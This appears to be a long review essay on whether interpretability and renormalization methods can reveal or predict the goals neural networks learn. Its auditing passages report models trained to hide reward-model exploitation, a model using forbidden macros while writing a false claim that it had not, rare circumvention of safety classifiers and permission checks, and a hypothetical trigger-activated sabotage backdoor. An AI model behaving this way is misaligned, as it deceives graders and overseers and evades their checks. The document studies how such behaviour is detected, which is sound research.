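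Taufeeque and colleagues call their agent a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. They say the standard it uses internally differs from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, but its path channels contain no measure of a route's length. It usually takes short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes, which nobody would have predicted from the reward alone.

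This account is much more complete than the one for the maze agent, since it covers both the target squares and the process that turns them into moves. The agent may not have a mesa-objective in the strict sense, because its preference for short routes is part of how the search runs, and there may be no separate objective that the search uses. The agent also pursues the goal its designers intended, so the study did not test whether circuit analysis can uncover a goal that nobody expected.

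### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a language model they had given a hidden objective. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they implanted 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these supposed biases, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

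Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people cannot play the game again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent instead, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They built 56 target models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

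With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful addition was a tool that had the target model continue many varied plain-text openings, which raised the rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or edit activations helped only with some targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models made false confessions.

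In one set of runs, the target model was secretly biased against regulating AI. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, but in 8 of 16 when it could see the model's sparse autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance. With a tool that supplied the beginnings of the model's answers, it discovered the bias in 15 of 16. In another case, the target model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its features clearly pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent still did not work out what the model was doing with those formats, so knowing what a model is processing is not always enough to identify its goal.

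Internals may still be useful for audits despite these results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. The implanted behaviours may also differ from goals that arise on their own. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a small, readable trace, which should make these models easier to interpret than a model whose goal developed gradually.

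Methods that don't trace circuits have had more success with hidden objectives. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest persona that can use a model's internal states. It tested the persona on a Llama model that Anthropic had trained to exploit false beliefs of this kind and to hide the exploitation. The persona detected the exploitation with 96% accuracy, while the model reported none of it when asked to review its answers. *Diff Mining* looks for tokens whose scores changed during fine-tuning. For a model with the 52 false beliefs, these included "iron" and "Aluminum", which point to a belief about chemical elements.

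*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to finding an objective among a model's features. The researchers added three hidden objectives to models from two families, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The feature for the implanted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. However, they searched activations from conversations in which the models were already pursuing the objectives, so an auditor would have learned much the same from reading the conversations. For example, the texts that most strongly activated the dessert feature included "Consider Lunaria Mousse".

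### Reading motives in recent models

Anthropic now uses evidence from inside its models when it assesses them before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The method trains two copies of the model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The descriptions improve because training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

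In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Nothing it wrote explained why, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way of misleading the grader. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, makes the stronger claim that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

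Such readings need independent support because the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, they may include a king who does not appear in it. Claims about general themes are more reliable, particularly when they recur at several positions in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a similar motive causally. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, while random changes had less effect. The result is good evidence that a representation of the reward influenced the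 answer, although the task was artificial and the model's behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt.

In another case, examining the model's internals made it seem less deceptive. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like a deliberate attempt to mislead the user. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, and a graph of the features that influenced the answer supported this. References to deception appeared only as the model wrote the number, so the researchers think it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A model that had planned to deceive could produce the same output, but it might behave differently when honesty mattered more.

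Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave their method to an AI agent auditing the model from the 2025 game. The agent found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools did. It could do this without the training data that earlier automated audits relied on.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses analyses of the model's internals to help check whether its alignment assessment is reliable. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, the model got around safety classifiers or permission checks. Anthropic judged from this monitoring that the model did so to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. But the model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its extended thinking, so developers may not always be able to rely on a model's written reasoning. In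 another assessment, Anthropic suppressed a model's internal representations of being evaluated and repeated its behavioural audits, which helps to check whether good behaviour depends on recognizing a test.

### What a circuit can miss

Even the best of these explanations are incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in their Sokoban network, which is tiny compared with a language model. An incomplete explanation may be enough to predict typical behaviour, but using it to predict goals is riskier, because the unexplained part of a network could matter most in the rare situations where two goals conflict.

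The choice of tool also affects the result, because sparse autoencoders do not give a unique set of features. If researchers infer different goals from two tools, they need a causal test to choose between them. Even then, the edit used in the test may push the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. In the Heist project, most of the successful edits to single channels used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity.

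A more basic difficulty is that a goal may have no single location. Mini and colleagues describe the maze agent's goals as redundant, distributed and dependent on context. A language model could similarly have thousands of learned habits that favour the same outcome in different situations. A complete list of the circuits would then be correct but hard to use, and a summary of the behaviour might describe the goal better. The three distances in the maze study are a modest example of such a summary.

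Circuit analysis also requires a network that already exists. Mini and colleagues could find the cheese channels only after training had produced them, whereas Elliott and colleagues predicted the general order of learning before they ran their experiments. Researchers can look for circuits during training, however. Bush and colleagues examined their agent after every million moves for the first 50 million, and found that its internal plans became readable at about the time it began to benefit from extra computation. Such checks could help identify a goal early, but they would not let a developer predict which goal the next training run will produce.

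### Does a correct mechanism forecast behaviour?

Defenders of circuit analysis can reply that, although it cannot predict which network training will produce, a correct account of a trained network's mechanism should predict what the network will do with new inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that an explanation based on the weights applies to every input, whereas one based on the effects of edits in particular prompts may hold only for those prompts.

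Their own work contains one of the clearest tests. They had trained the agent only on boards of 10 by 10 squares. On a much larger board, it would need to maintain much longer paths, so they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The agent then solved a 40 by 40 level. This strongly supports their account of the mechanism, but the test involved a single level and a modified network, so it does not establish how well the account predicts the original network's behaviour on unfamiliar boards. Bush and colleagues also saw sensible plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, but they reported individual examples and did not measure how accurate any forecasts were.

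Tests of this kind seem to be rare, especially for goals. In the maze study, Mini and colleagues used three distances measured outside the network to predict whether the agent would choose the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been wrong in 28.6% of the mazes, and using the distances reduced this to 17.6%. They did not test whether the cheese channels could reduce it further. *AuditBench* compared internal and behavioural methods directly, and the behavioural ones did better, but it measured how often an investigator could identify a behaviour that the model already had. It did not test whether knowing a circuit helps to predict what a model will do when its goals first conflict.

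## Can renormalization connect the fine and the coarse descriptions?

Circuit analysis can produce more detail than anyone could use for a large model, while aggregate theory leaves out most of what distinguishes one goal from another. Physicists had a similar problem relating atoms to materials, and renormalization is one of their main methods for solving it. They coarse-grain a detailed description in small steps and calculate at each step which parameters become more important and which become less so. If researchers could do this for a neural network, they could start from its features and circuits, coarse-grain them step by step, and see whether anything like a goal is among the quantities that remain.

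### Summing out every second spin

The simplest exact example is a long chain of atomic magnets, called spins, that point up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(Ks₁s₂ + Ks₂s₃ + Ks₃s₄ + …)

The coupling K measures how strong this tendency is compared with the disturbing effect of heat. When K = 1, two neighbours are e² (about 7.4) times as likely to agree as to disagree.

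Suppose a physicist cares only about the odd-numbered spins. To remove s₂, the physicist adds up the probabilities for its two possible values. Since s₂ appears in only two terms, the sum is

exp[K(s₁ + s₃)] + exp[−K(s₁ + s₃)]

This equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree, where cosh x is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. With s₂ gone, s₁ and s₃ are therefore cosh 2K times as likely to agree as to disagree. A direct coupling K′ between them would make this ratio e^(2K′), so

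K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

The same calculation works for every even-numbered spin and leaves a chain of the same kind, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. If the coupling starts at K = 1, three steps reduce it to 0.66, 0.35 and then 0.11, leaving only every eighth spin.

The new chain describes the remaining spins exactly. In the original chain, the average product of two spins eight places apart is (tanh K)⁸, or 0.113 for K = 1. After three steps those two spins are neighbours, and their weaker coupling gives the same average.

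### Relevant parameters, fixed points and universality

If the physicist keeps going, any finite coupling K approaches zero, so on a large enough scale the chain looks like a collection of independent spins. K = 0 is a fixed point, meaning that another step leaves it unchanged. Infinite K, with all the spins aligned, is another fixed point.

This is an example of universality, and systems that approach the same fixed point form a universality class. Magnets in two or three dimensions have a more interesting fixed point, which governs their behaviour at the critical temperature. Near that temperature, some magnets obey the same scaling laws as a fluid near its own critical point, although the two have little in common at the atomic level.

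A parameter is relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on the nearby fixed point. Near K = 0, the coupling is irrelevant because each step roughly squares it. Near perfect alignment, u = e^(−2K), the odds that two neighbours disagree, is easier to follow. Each step changes u to 2u/(1 + u²), which nearly doubles it when it is small, so u is relevant. With K = 5, the odds of disagreement are about 1 in 22,000. After ten steps, when the remaining neighbours are spins that started 1,024 places apart, the odds are about 1 in 22. A rate of disagreement that an observer could hardly detect between neighbours therefore determines how well distant parts of the chain agree.

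### Layers as coarse-graining steps

An image network seems to treat its input in a similar way. Early layers may respond to edges and later ones to whole objects, as though each layer discarded some detail. In 2014, Mehta and Schwab developed this analogy for restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network that learns the probability distribution of its data through a set of hidden units. They argued that the hidden units summarize the data much as a method by the physicist Leo Kadanoff summarizes many spins with fewer. Critics replied that, without further assumptions, the hidden units do not always capture the large-scale features that physicists want to keep. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this debate.

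The criticism matters because training a network to reproduce its data does not particularly favour large-scale patterns over local ones. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2018) therefore designed a method to favour large-scale patterns. It searches for the short summary of a small region of a material that gives the most information about a distant region. A buffer between the two regions excludes short-range patterns. In the spin chain, if the distant region lies to the right, the best summary is the rightmost spin of the small region, since the other spins add no further information. The method has worked on several physical systems, but it uses machine learning to study materials and does not explain trained networks.

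Some theorists still pursue the layer-by-layer analogy. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) treats a fully connected network as renormalizing its input data, with the last hidden layer holding the features that decide the output. It assumes that the data come from a mathematically convenient family of distributions. It also assumes training by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes less random, which is very different from how engineers train language models.

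A related approach, which has been more useful in practice, tracks how similar two inputs look from one layer to the next in an untrained network. Depending on how the random initial weights are chosen, all inputs may become indistinguishable in the late layers, or tiny differences may grow until similar inputs look unrelated. Engineers can choose weights near the boundary between these cases, where signals pass through many layers intact. This helps them make a network trainable, but the analysis describes the network before training, when it has no goal to find.

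### Removing the weak modes of a kernel

Ringel and several collaborators coarse-grain the patterns a network could learn, instead of its layers. They start from the infinite-width limit in which training leaves the features unchanged. In that limit, what the network learns depends on a kernel, a function that measures how strongly its outputs for two inputs vary together before training. The kernel has modes, which are patterns of output across many inputs, and each mode has a strength λ. With n training examples, the network learns on average a fraction

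λ/(λ + σ²/n)

of each mode, where σ² is a setting called the ridge parameter that controls how much error the fit tolerates. With σ² = 1 and 100 examples, the network learns 99% of a mode of strength 1, but only 1% of a mode of strength 0.0001.

Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, remove the weakest modes a few at a time. In the simplest case, the only effect on the remaining modes is that σ² increases by the sum of the removed modes' strengths. If 1,000 removed modes each have a strength of 0.0005, σ² rises from 1 to 1.5, and the network learns 40% of a mode of strength 0.01 instead of 50%. The procedure stops at the first mode that the network can learn from the data, so the amount of data determines the resolution of the description.

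If the strength of the k-th mode falls as k^(−(1+α)), the function to be learned follows the same pattern, and σ² starts at zero, the calculation gives a scaling law in which the error falls as n^(−α). Other theorists had already derived the same exponent by a different method. The exponent comes from a property of the data and the kernel, without any fitting to training runs, but it applies only to networks that do not learn features.

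Howard, Jefferson and colleagues also tested a case in which a removed mode was closely related to one they kept. The standard theory gives an average output of zero, while theirs gives a small nonzero output. Their simulations on random datasets of 100 points confirmed the effect. Researchers who discard detail may therefore have to track how it affects what remains. However, the test was a kernel calculation on artificial data, not a trained network.

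Their method also omits the step in which physicists rescale the coarser system to compare it with the original, so it cannot classify parameters as relevant or irrelevant. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add this step and a weak interaction between modes, of the kind that a finite width or a different loss could produce. They find that the interaction is relevant, but more data makes the coarse-graining stop sooner, so the interaction grows less. Models that differ on small datasets should therefore become more alike on large ones, a form of universality.

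The analogy with physics is imperfect even here. Because the modes come in discrete steps and do not interact locally, the interaction has a range of growth exponents instead of a single one. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this range a scaling interval. For one setting of their model with α = 0.2, their formula gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4. All of these values are positive, so the interaction grows. A range that included both positive and negative values would not show whether the interaction grows or shrinks.

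The theory gives a way to adjust a small system so that it behaves like a larger one. In simulations of a simplified model, a system with 500 examples made larger errors than one with 1,000 when both had the same settings. Adjusting the ridge parameter and the interaction strength as the theory prescribed made the smaller system's errors match those of the larger one on the modes they had in common. This specific prediction succeeded, but it concerns errors rather than the goals a network learns.

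### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues, a group of physicists and AI safety researchers, want to apply these ideas to the study of features and circuits, an agenda they call scale-aware interpretability. They think researchers could use the framework to identify which details of a network are safe to ignore, but they do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics.

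They distinguish implicit from explicit renormalization. Implicit renormalization is the coarse-graining a network performs on its data as it learns or processes an input. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Heavy noise hides textures and edges but leaves the overall composition recognizable, so the noise level acts as a scale. A language model may similarly track the topic or speaker over long stretches of text while handling grammar word by word. Nobody sets this scale in advance, and there may be several.

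Researchers perform explicit renormalization on a trained network to understand it. Sparse autoencoders are an example, because a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several. A "scientist" feature might become separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The larger autoencoder gives a more detailed description, but the researcher chooses its size, and the resulting level of detail may not match any that the network uses.

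Two newer kinds of autoencoder offer some reassurance. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested sets of features, and the smallest sets learn mostly broad ones. Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose features one at a time to explain what earlier choices left out, and the early choices also tend to be broad. Greenspan and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the order from coarse to fine belongs to the network's representations and is not just a product of the autoencoder.

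The agenda asks more of a method than a readable list of features. Researchers would have to specify the features they start from, a scale, and one or more measurements they care about, with an acceptable error for each. The method should then return a smaller set of features, rank them by their effect on those measurements, and limit the possible effect of everything it left out. This last property is called separation of scales. If X is the measurement, c the coarse description, and d and d′ any two versions of the discarded detail, it requires that

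|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

Suppose X is the probability that a model deletes a user's files, and ε is 0.001. Once researchers know the coarse features, changing the discarded detail can alter that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. A learned goal that met this condition would pass the test that finer detail should add little to predictions of behaviour. Current autoencoders do not guarantee such a limit, because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and a small reconstruction error could still have a large effect on what the model does.

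Greenspan and colleagues plan to build a toy model in which researchers know the true levels of structure in the data and can check how a network represents them. They also plan to build a general tool that would extract features from real models at an adjustable resolution. They hope to repeat the history of sparse autoencoders, which became a mainstream tool less than a year after researchers published a toy model of superposition. Neither the general tool nor a bound of the kind above exists yet for a language model.

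### Evidence from trained networks

The most convincing result so far concerns diffusion models. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) began with artificial data in which a label produces a few symbols, each symbol produces several smaller ones, and so on down to the individual parts of the input. They calculated that if a model adds noise to an example and then removes it, the restored example should often belong to its original class until the noise passes a critical amount, at which point the probability should drop sharply. They confirmed the drop on real data. A theory of levels of structure had predicted how a coarse property, the class of an image, would behave in a trained network.

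Other experiments have been smaller. Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023) used renormalization to decide which weights to remove from a toy autoencoder. They discarded the directions in weight space with the least Fisher information, which measures how much a small change to the weights affects the probabilities the model assigns to data. Berman and colleagues also built a network that summarizes images of handwritten digits by the correlations among up to three pixels at a time. Classifiers could still recognize the digits in images generated from these summaries.

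*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest to the procedure for the spin chain. It studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later starts to generalize. The researchers combined 500 neurons into 250 blocks and calculated two couplings before and after. They fitted a formula that relates the old couplings to the new ones near the moment of grokking. For the spin chain, a physicist can derive the corresponding formula exactly. A fitted formula describes the transition but gives less reason than a derived one to expect the same relation in another network.

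A proposal on the blog Fruit of Preterition would derive the number of groups from the network itself. It starts with a kernel that measures how strongly training on one example would change the output for another. The kernel defines a random walk between examples, in which steps between strongly connected examples are more likely. Groups that the walk rarely leaves become the coarse variables. Each eigenvalue λ of this process corresponds to a lifetime of −1/ln λ steps, which is about 100 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.99 and 1.4 for one of 0.5. A large gap like this is a natural place to stop adding groups, while the lack of a gap suggests that no clean coarse description exists at that scale. The proposal would also group weights this way, but separately for each group of inputs, since one weight may belong to different circuits in different contexts.

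### Distance, fixed points and the choice of measurement

Renormalization is much easier in a magnet because its atoms have positions. Physicists can combine neighbours and be confident that distant atoms interact weakly. The neurons in a typical fully connected layer have no such positions, since swapping any two, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Researchers can define distance by the positions of words in a text, by similarity according to a kernel, or in other ways, and each choice may lead to a different coarse description. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post that makes the case for these methods, identifies at least three competing scales: the width of the network, its depth, and a characteristic scale of the data. An interaction that is weak because the network is wide may still become important as the number of layers grows.

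Networks may also have no useful fixed points. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why they must, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues did not find the conventional kind that governs critical magnets, because their equations change with the scale. Without a meaningful fixed point, researchers must stop at the scale of the behaviour they want to predict. If they continue, they may end up with an accurate description of something that no longer has structure, as happens when the spin chain reaches K = 0.

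The lack of fixed points would especially limit a theory of goals. If networks fell into universality classes, each with its own goal, small differences in the random seed or the data would not change a network's goal unless they moved it into another class. The copies of BERT that ended up in separate basins suggest that something like this is possible. But nobody has derived such classes for goals, and the convergence of representations in capable models does not show that they exist.

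A commenter on the post *Renormalization Redux* raised a further objection, using the example of a tiger described only by chemical measurements at millions of points, listed in random order. An aggregate theory might recover the tiger's temperature, but the commenter questioned whether it could discover cells and organs and predict what the tiger will do. Trained networks, like tigers, may have highly specialized parts. A co-author of the post replied that physicists can handle irregular materials such as a metal with impurities by describing the nearest impurities individually and averaging over the rest. Researchers could similarly describe a network's behaviour in one situation with a few explicit circuits and treat the others statistically. This would connect the fine and coarse descriptions, but the co-author presented it as a hope. *Renormalization Redux* also acknowledges that the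 near-Gaussian methods behind much of this work succeed on handwritten digits partly because that task is unusually easy for them.

Even with a good notion of distance, which details are relevant depends on what researchers measure. A method that preserved only the CoinRun agent's training reward would discard the difference between seeking the coin and running to the right, but one that preserved where the agent goes after someone moves the coin would keep it.

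Renormalization might preserve goals if researchers applied it to time. In CoinRun, the details of a jump matter for a moment, while a tendency to go right affects the whole level. A method that kept the variables with the longest influence would therefore remove the jumps first. Greenspan and colleagues review related methods that find long-lasting variables in physical and biological systems. They also describe a definition by Rosas and colleagues (2024), in which a coarse level is self-contained if knowing the finer details would not improve predictions of its future. In a simple maze, an agent's goal and position together might come close to meeting this definition. Researchers could test the idea on an agent with a known goal.

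### A behaviour triggered by one input in a million

Renormalization is most dangerous as a guide to goals when an important behaviour is rare. Suppose a trigger that appears in one input in a million makes an otherwise normal model sabotage its task. If the sabotage adds 5 to the loss on that input, it raises the average loss by only 0.000005. Researchers who wanted to preserve the average loss to within 0.001 could discard this behaviour and 199 others like it. Yet a service that handled 100 million ordinary requests a day would encounter the trigger about 100 times a day, and someone who knew the trigger could use it at will. Averaging Fisher information over ordinary data has the same weakness, because a weight that matters only for the trigger affects only one input in a million.

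A related problem arises in physics with dangerously irrelevant parameters, which shrink under coarse-graining but give the wrong answer if set to zero. In one standard model of a magnet, the magnetization is proportional to 1/√u, where u can shrink at each coarse-graining step. Setting u to zero because it is small makes the predicted magnetization infinite. Greenspan and colleagues list features of this kind among the ways their programme could fail.

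They recommend choosing measurements that matter for safety and then limiting how much the discarded detail can change them. In the example, researchers could measure the highest probability of sabotage on any input. The trigger raises this from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the features behind it become highly relevant even if they are rarely active. This is the right kind of measurement, but it requires someone to think of sabotage beforehand and define it precisely. A model with an unexpected goal might do harm that none of the chosen measurements covers.

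Such a limit is also hard to establish by testing. Researchers would need about 3 million random inputs to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, so they would have to derive the limit from the network's structure. Greenspan and colleagues expect that probabilistic limits are achievable, but would prefer strict ones. They expect the strongest guarantees in toy models first and accept that these may weaken in realistic models. The difference between probabilistic and strict limits matters here because a limit that holds for 99.99% of inputs allows 100 exceptions per million.

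If researchers tried many ways of coarse-graining a model and every time the discarded detail could still change the chosen measurement by a large amount, the failure would be evidence that the behaviour depends on particular parts of the network. They would then have to look for those parts directly.

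## Where have aggregate theory and circuit analysis been combined?

Several projects have combined the two approaches by taking a mechanism already found inside a network and using a theory of training to derive why the network learned it. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to support each other in this way. Nobody has yet done the more ambitious version, which is to coarse-grain a network's circuits step by step until a goal emerges. Explaining a known circuit is easier than predicting an unknown one, so it matters in each case whether the circuit's discovery or the theory's derivation came first, and whether the theory predicted anything not yet observed.

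### Modular addition

The best-studied case is addition modulo a prime number, where sums wrap round, so that 4 + 5 = 2 modulo 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The transformer had memorized these pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it could add the remaining pairs only after about 10,000.

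They examined the weights and activations and found that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For 4 + 5 modulo 7, the algorithm works like this:

1. Each number becomes an angle. One step is 360°/7, or 51.4°, so 4 becomes 205.7° and 5 becomes 257.1°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.90, −0.43) for 4 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5.
2. The network combines the two angles A and B using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and a similar one for the sine. The result is (−0.22, 0.97), which corresponds to 102.9°, or two steps round the circle.
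3. Each possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the difference between its own angle and this total. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.62 for 1 and 3, and negative for the others.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore repeats the calculation at five frequencies, multiplying the basic step by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%.

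Four more networks with different random seeds learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. A macroscopic variable has to be reproducible, so the algorithm could be one but the frequencies could not. All of these networks add correctly, so someone who only wants to predict their answers can ignore the frequencies.

Knowing the circuit also let Nanda and colleagues track its gradual formation. They measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training using only its final frequencies. The circuit had been forming for thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped. But they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

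### Why the network learns rotations

In this case the circuit came before the theory. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler network whose hidden neurons square their input. Squaring supplies the products that the trigonometric identity needs, because (x + y)² contains 2xy. Training with a slight penalty on large weights favours solutions with a large margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's when the overall size of the weights is fixed. They proved that in a wide enough network with the largest possible margin, every neuron uses a single frequency.

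The reason is that a neuron's contribution at each frequency is the product of three strengths, one for each input and one for the output. If the neuron splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71, of its original value. Each product then falls to about 0.35, so the two together give only 0.71 of what a single frequency would. Less orderly solutions can also answer every sum correctly, but they have smaller margins, so the margin here determines the mechanism without affecting behaviour.

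The theorem also requires the network to use every frequency (56 for p = 113), whereas the transformers used three to five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same contrast between simple networks and transformers, and adds that changing the hyperparameters can lead to a different circuit. The margin argument therefore explains why the features are waves but doesn't predict which waves a transformer will use.

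Kunin and colleagues used alternating gradient flows, their method for predicting which dormant neurons become active next, to predict the order in which a network learns frequencies. They represented each number by a shifted copy of one pattern, which let them control how strongly each frequency appeared in the data. In their theory, the network learns the strongest frequency first, and the estimated wait for a frequency of strength s is proportional to 1/s³. Halving the strength therefore makes the wait eight times as long if the dormant neurons start at the same size. In a test with p = 20 and three frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them in the predicted order, and the method's predictions closely matched the whole course of training. Researchers already knew about the wave features, but the rule for their order was new.

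Usually each number has its own input, so all frequencies have equal strength and the rule predicts a tie. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random initial weights break the tie. Each wave in a neuron has a phase, which is its starting point on the circle, and the circuit works only if the phase of the output equals the sum of the input phases. In each neuron, the frequency that starts closest to this condition comes to dominate. One could in principle predict the dominant frequencies from the initial weights, but not with a theory that uses only the data and the settings.

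### From addition to other groups

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from pairs of numbers to sequences, and from addition to any finite group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. The group's irreducible representations, which describe the operations as small matrices, replace frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) takes a similar approach and treats modular addition and the logical operation XOR as versions of one task.

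In the simplest case, the theory gives a representation of dimension n (the number of rows in its matrices) a priority of

1/n^((k−1)/2)

where k is the length of the sequence. A two-dimensional representation therefore has 71% of the priority of a one-dimensional one when k = 2, but only 25% when k = 5. The network should learn the one-dimensional representation first, and the delay before it learns the other should grow with the length of the sequence.

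The circuit study *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) suggested that networks learn low-dimensional representations first, but the order was hard to detect. Marchetti and colleagues derived this order from a theory of training. Their theory also explained that the effect is subtle for pairs of operations, the case earlier studies had examined, and predicted that it would be clearer for longer sequences. When they trained networks on sequences of two to five triangle operations, the delay before the networks learned higher-dimensional representations grew with length, as predicted. They also changed the size of the initial weights between lengths, so the delays are not strictly comparable. Even so, this is one of the best examples of combining the two approaches.

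The theory assumes two layers and tiny initial weights. With some common types of neuron, the networks seemed to learn several representations at once. Marchetti and colleagues also construct deeper networks that solve the task with far fewer neurons, but they do not prove that training would find those solutions.

Knowing the structure of a task can also correct a circuit analysis. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo p found a confusing mixture of all the frequencies because, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they used frequencies suited to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one particular number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Analyzed with frequencies suited to the exponents, the network uses only a few, and its algorithm is again a rotation. A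 researcher who finds no simple representation of a goal may similarly be using the wrong terms to describe the network.

### Predicting a switch between two circuits

None of these derivations predicts a difference in behaviour, because the networks all learn to give the right answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) comes closer to the question of which goals a network learns, because it compares two circuits that both fit the training data but behave differently on new sums. One memorizes the training examples and the other uses the trigonometric algorithm.

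The comparison depends on a coarse quantity, efficiency, which is how large the output scores are for weights of a given size. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general one does not. Training should therefore favour the general circuit above a critical amount of data. This led to the surprising prediction that a network that has already learned to generalize should lose the ability if training continues on too small a dataset. The researchers already knew both circuits, but they predicted the switch between them before observing it in experiments.

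### Induction heads

By reverse-engineering small language models, researchers found induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions Marie Curie and later repeats the word "Marie". An attention head in an early layer has already marked "Curie" as following "Marie". When "Marie" reappears, the induction head in a later layer detects that mark and makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form early and abruptly in training, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier parts of a text.

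Researchers therefore identified the circuit before they had theories of why it appears suddenly. A plausible explanation is that the two heads are little use without each other, so neither gets a strong training signal until the other has begun to work. The weights in a two-layer linear network depend on each other in a similar way, and they also grow rapidly after a long plateau.

Kunin and colleagues studied a related case, a single-layer attention model that learns to fit lines. Each head multiplies three sets of weights, so while all three are small, the head has almost no effect and learns very slowly. The estimated wait before a head becomes active is proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the variance of the inputs along the direction the head learns, so halving the variance quadruples the wait. This explains sudden jumps in one form of learning from a prompt, but a single layer cannot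 form the two-step circuit.

Gautam Reddy came closer in 2023 with a small attention-only network that did form an induction head. Reddy traced the head's sudden appearance to three parts of the computation that the network learns one after another, each making the next easier to learn. These models mostly reproduce a jump researchers had already observed. Predicting when a large language model will acquire a new circuit is much harder.

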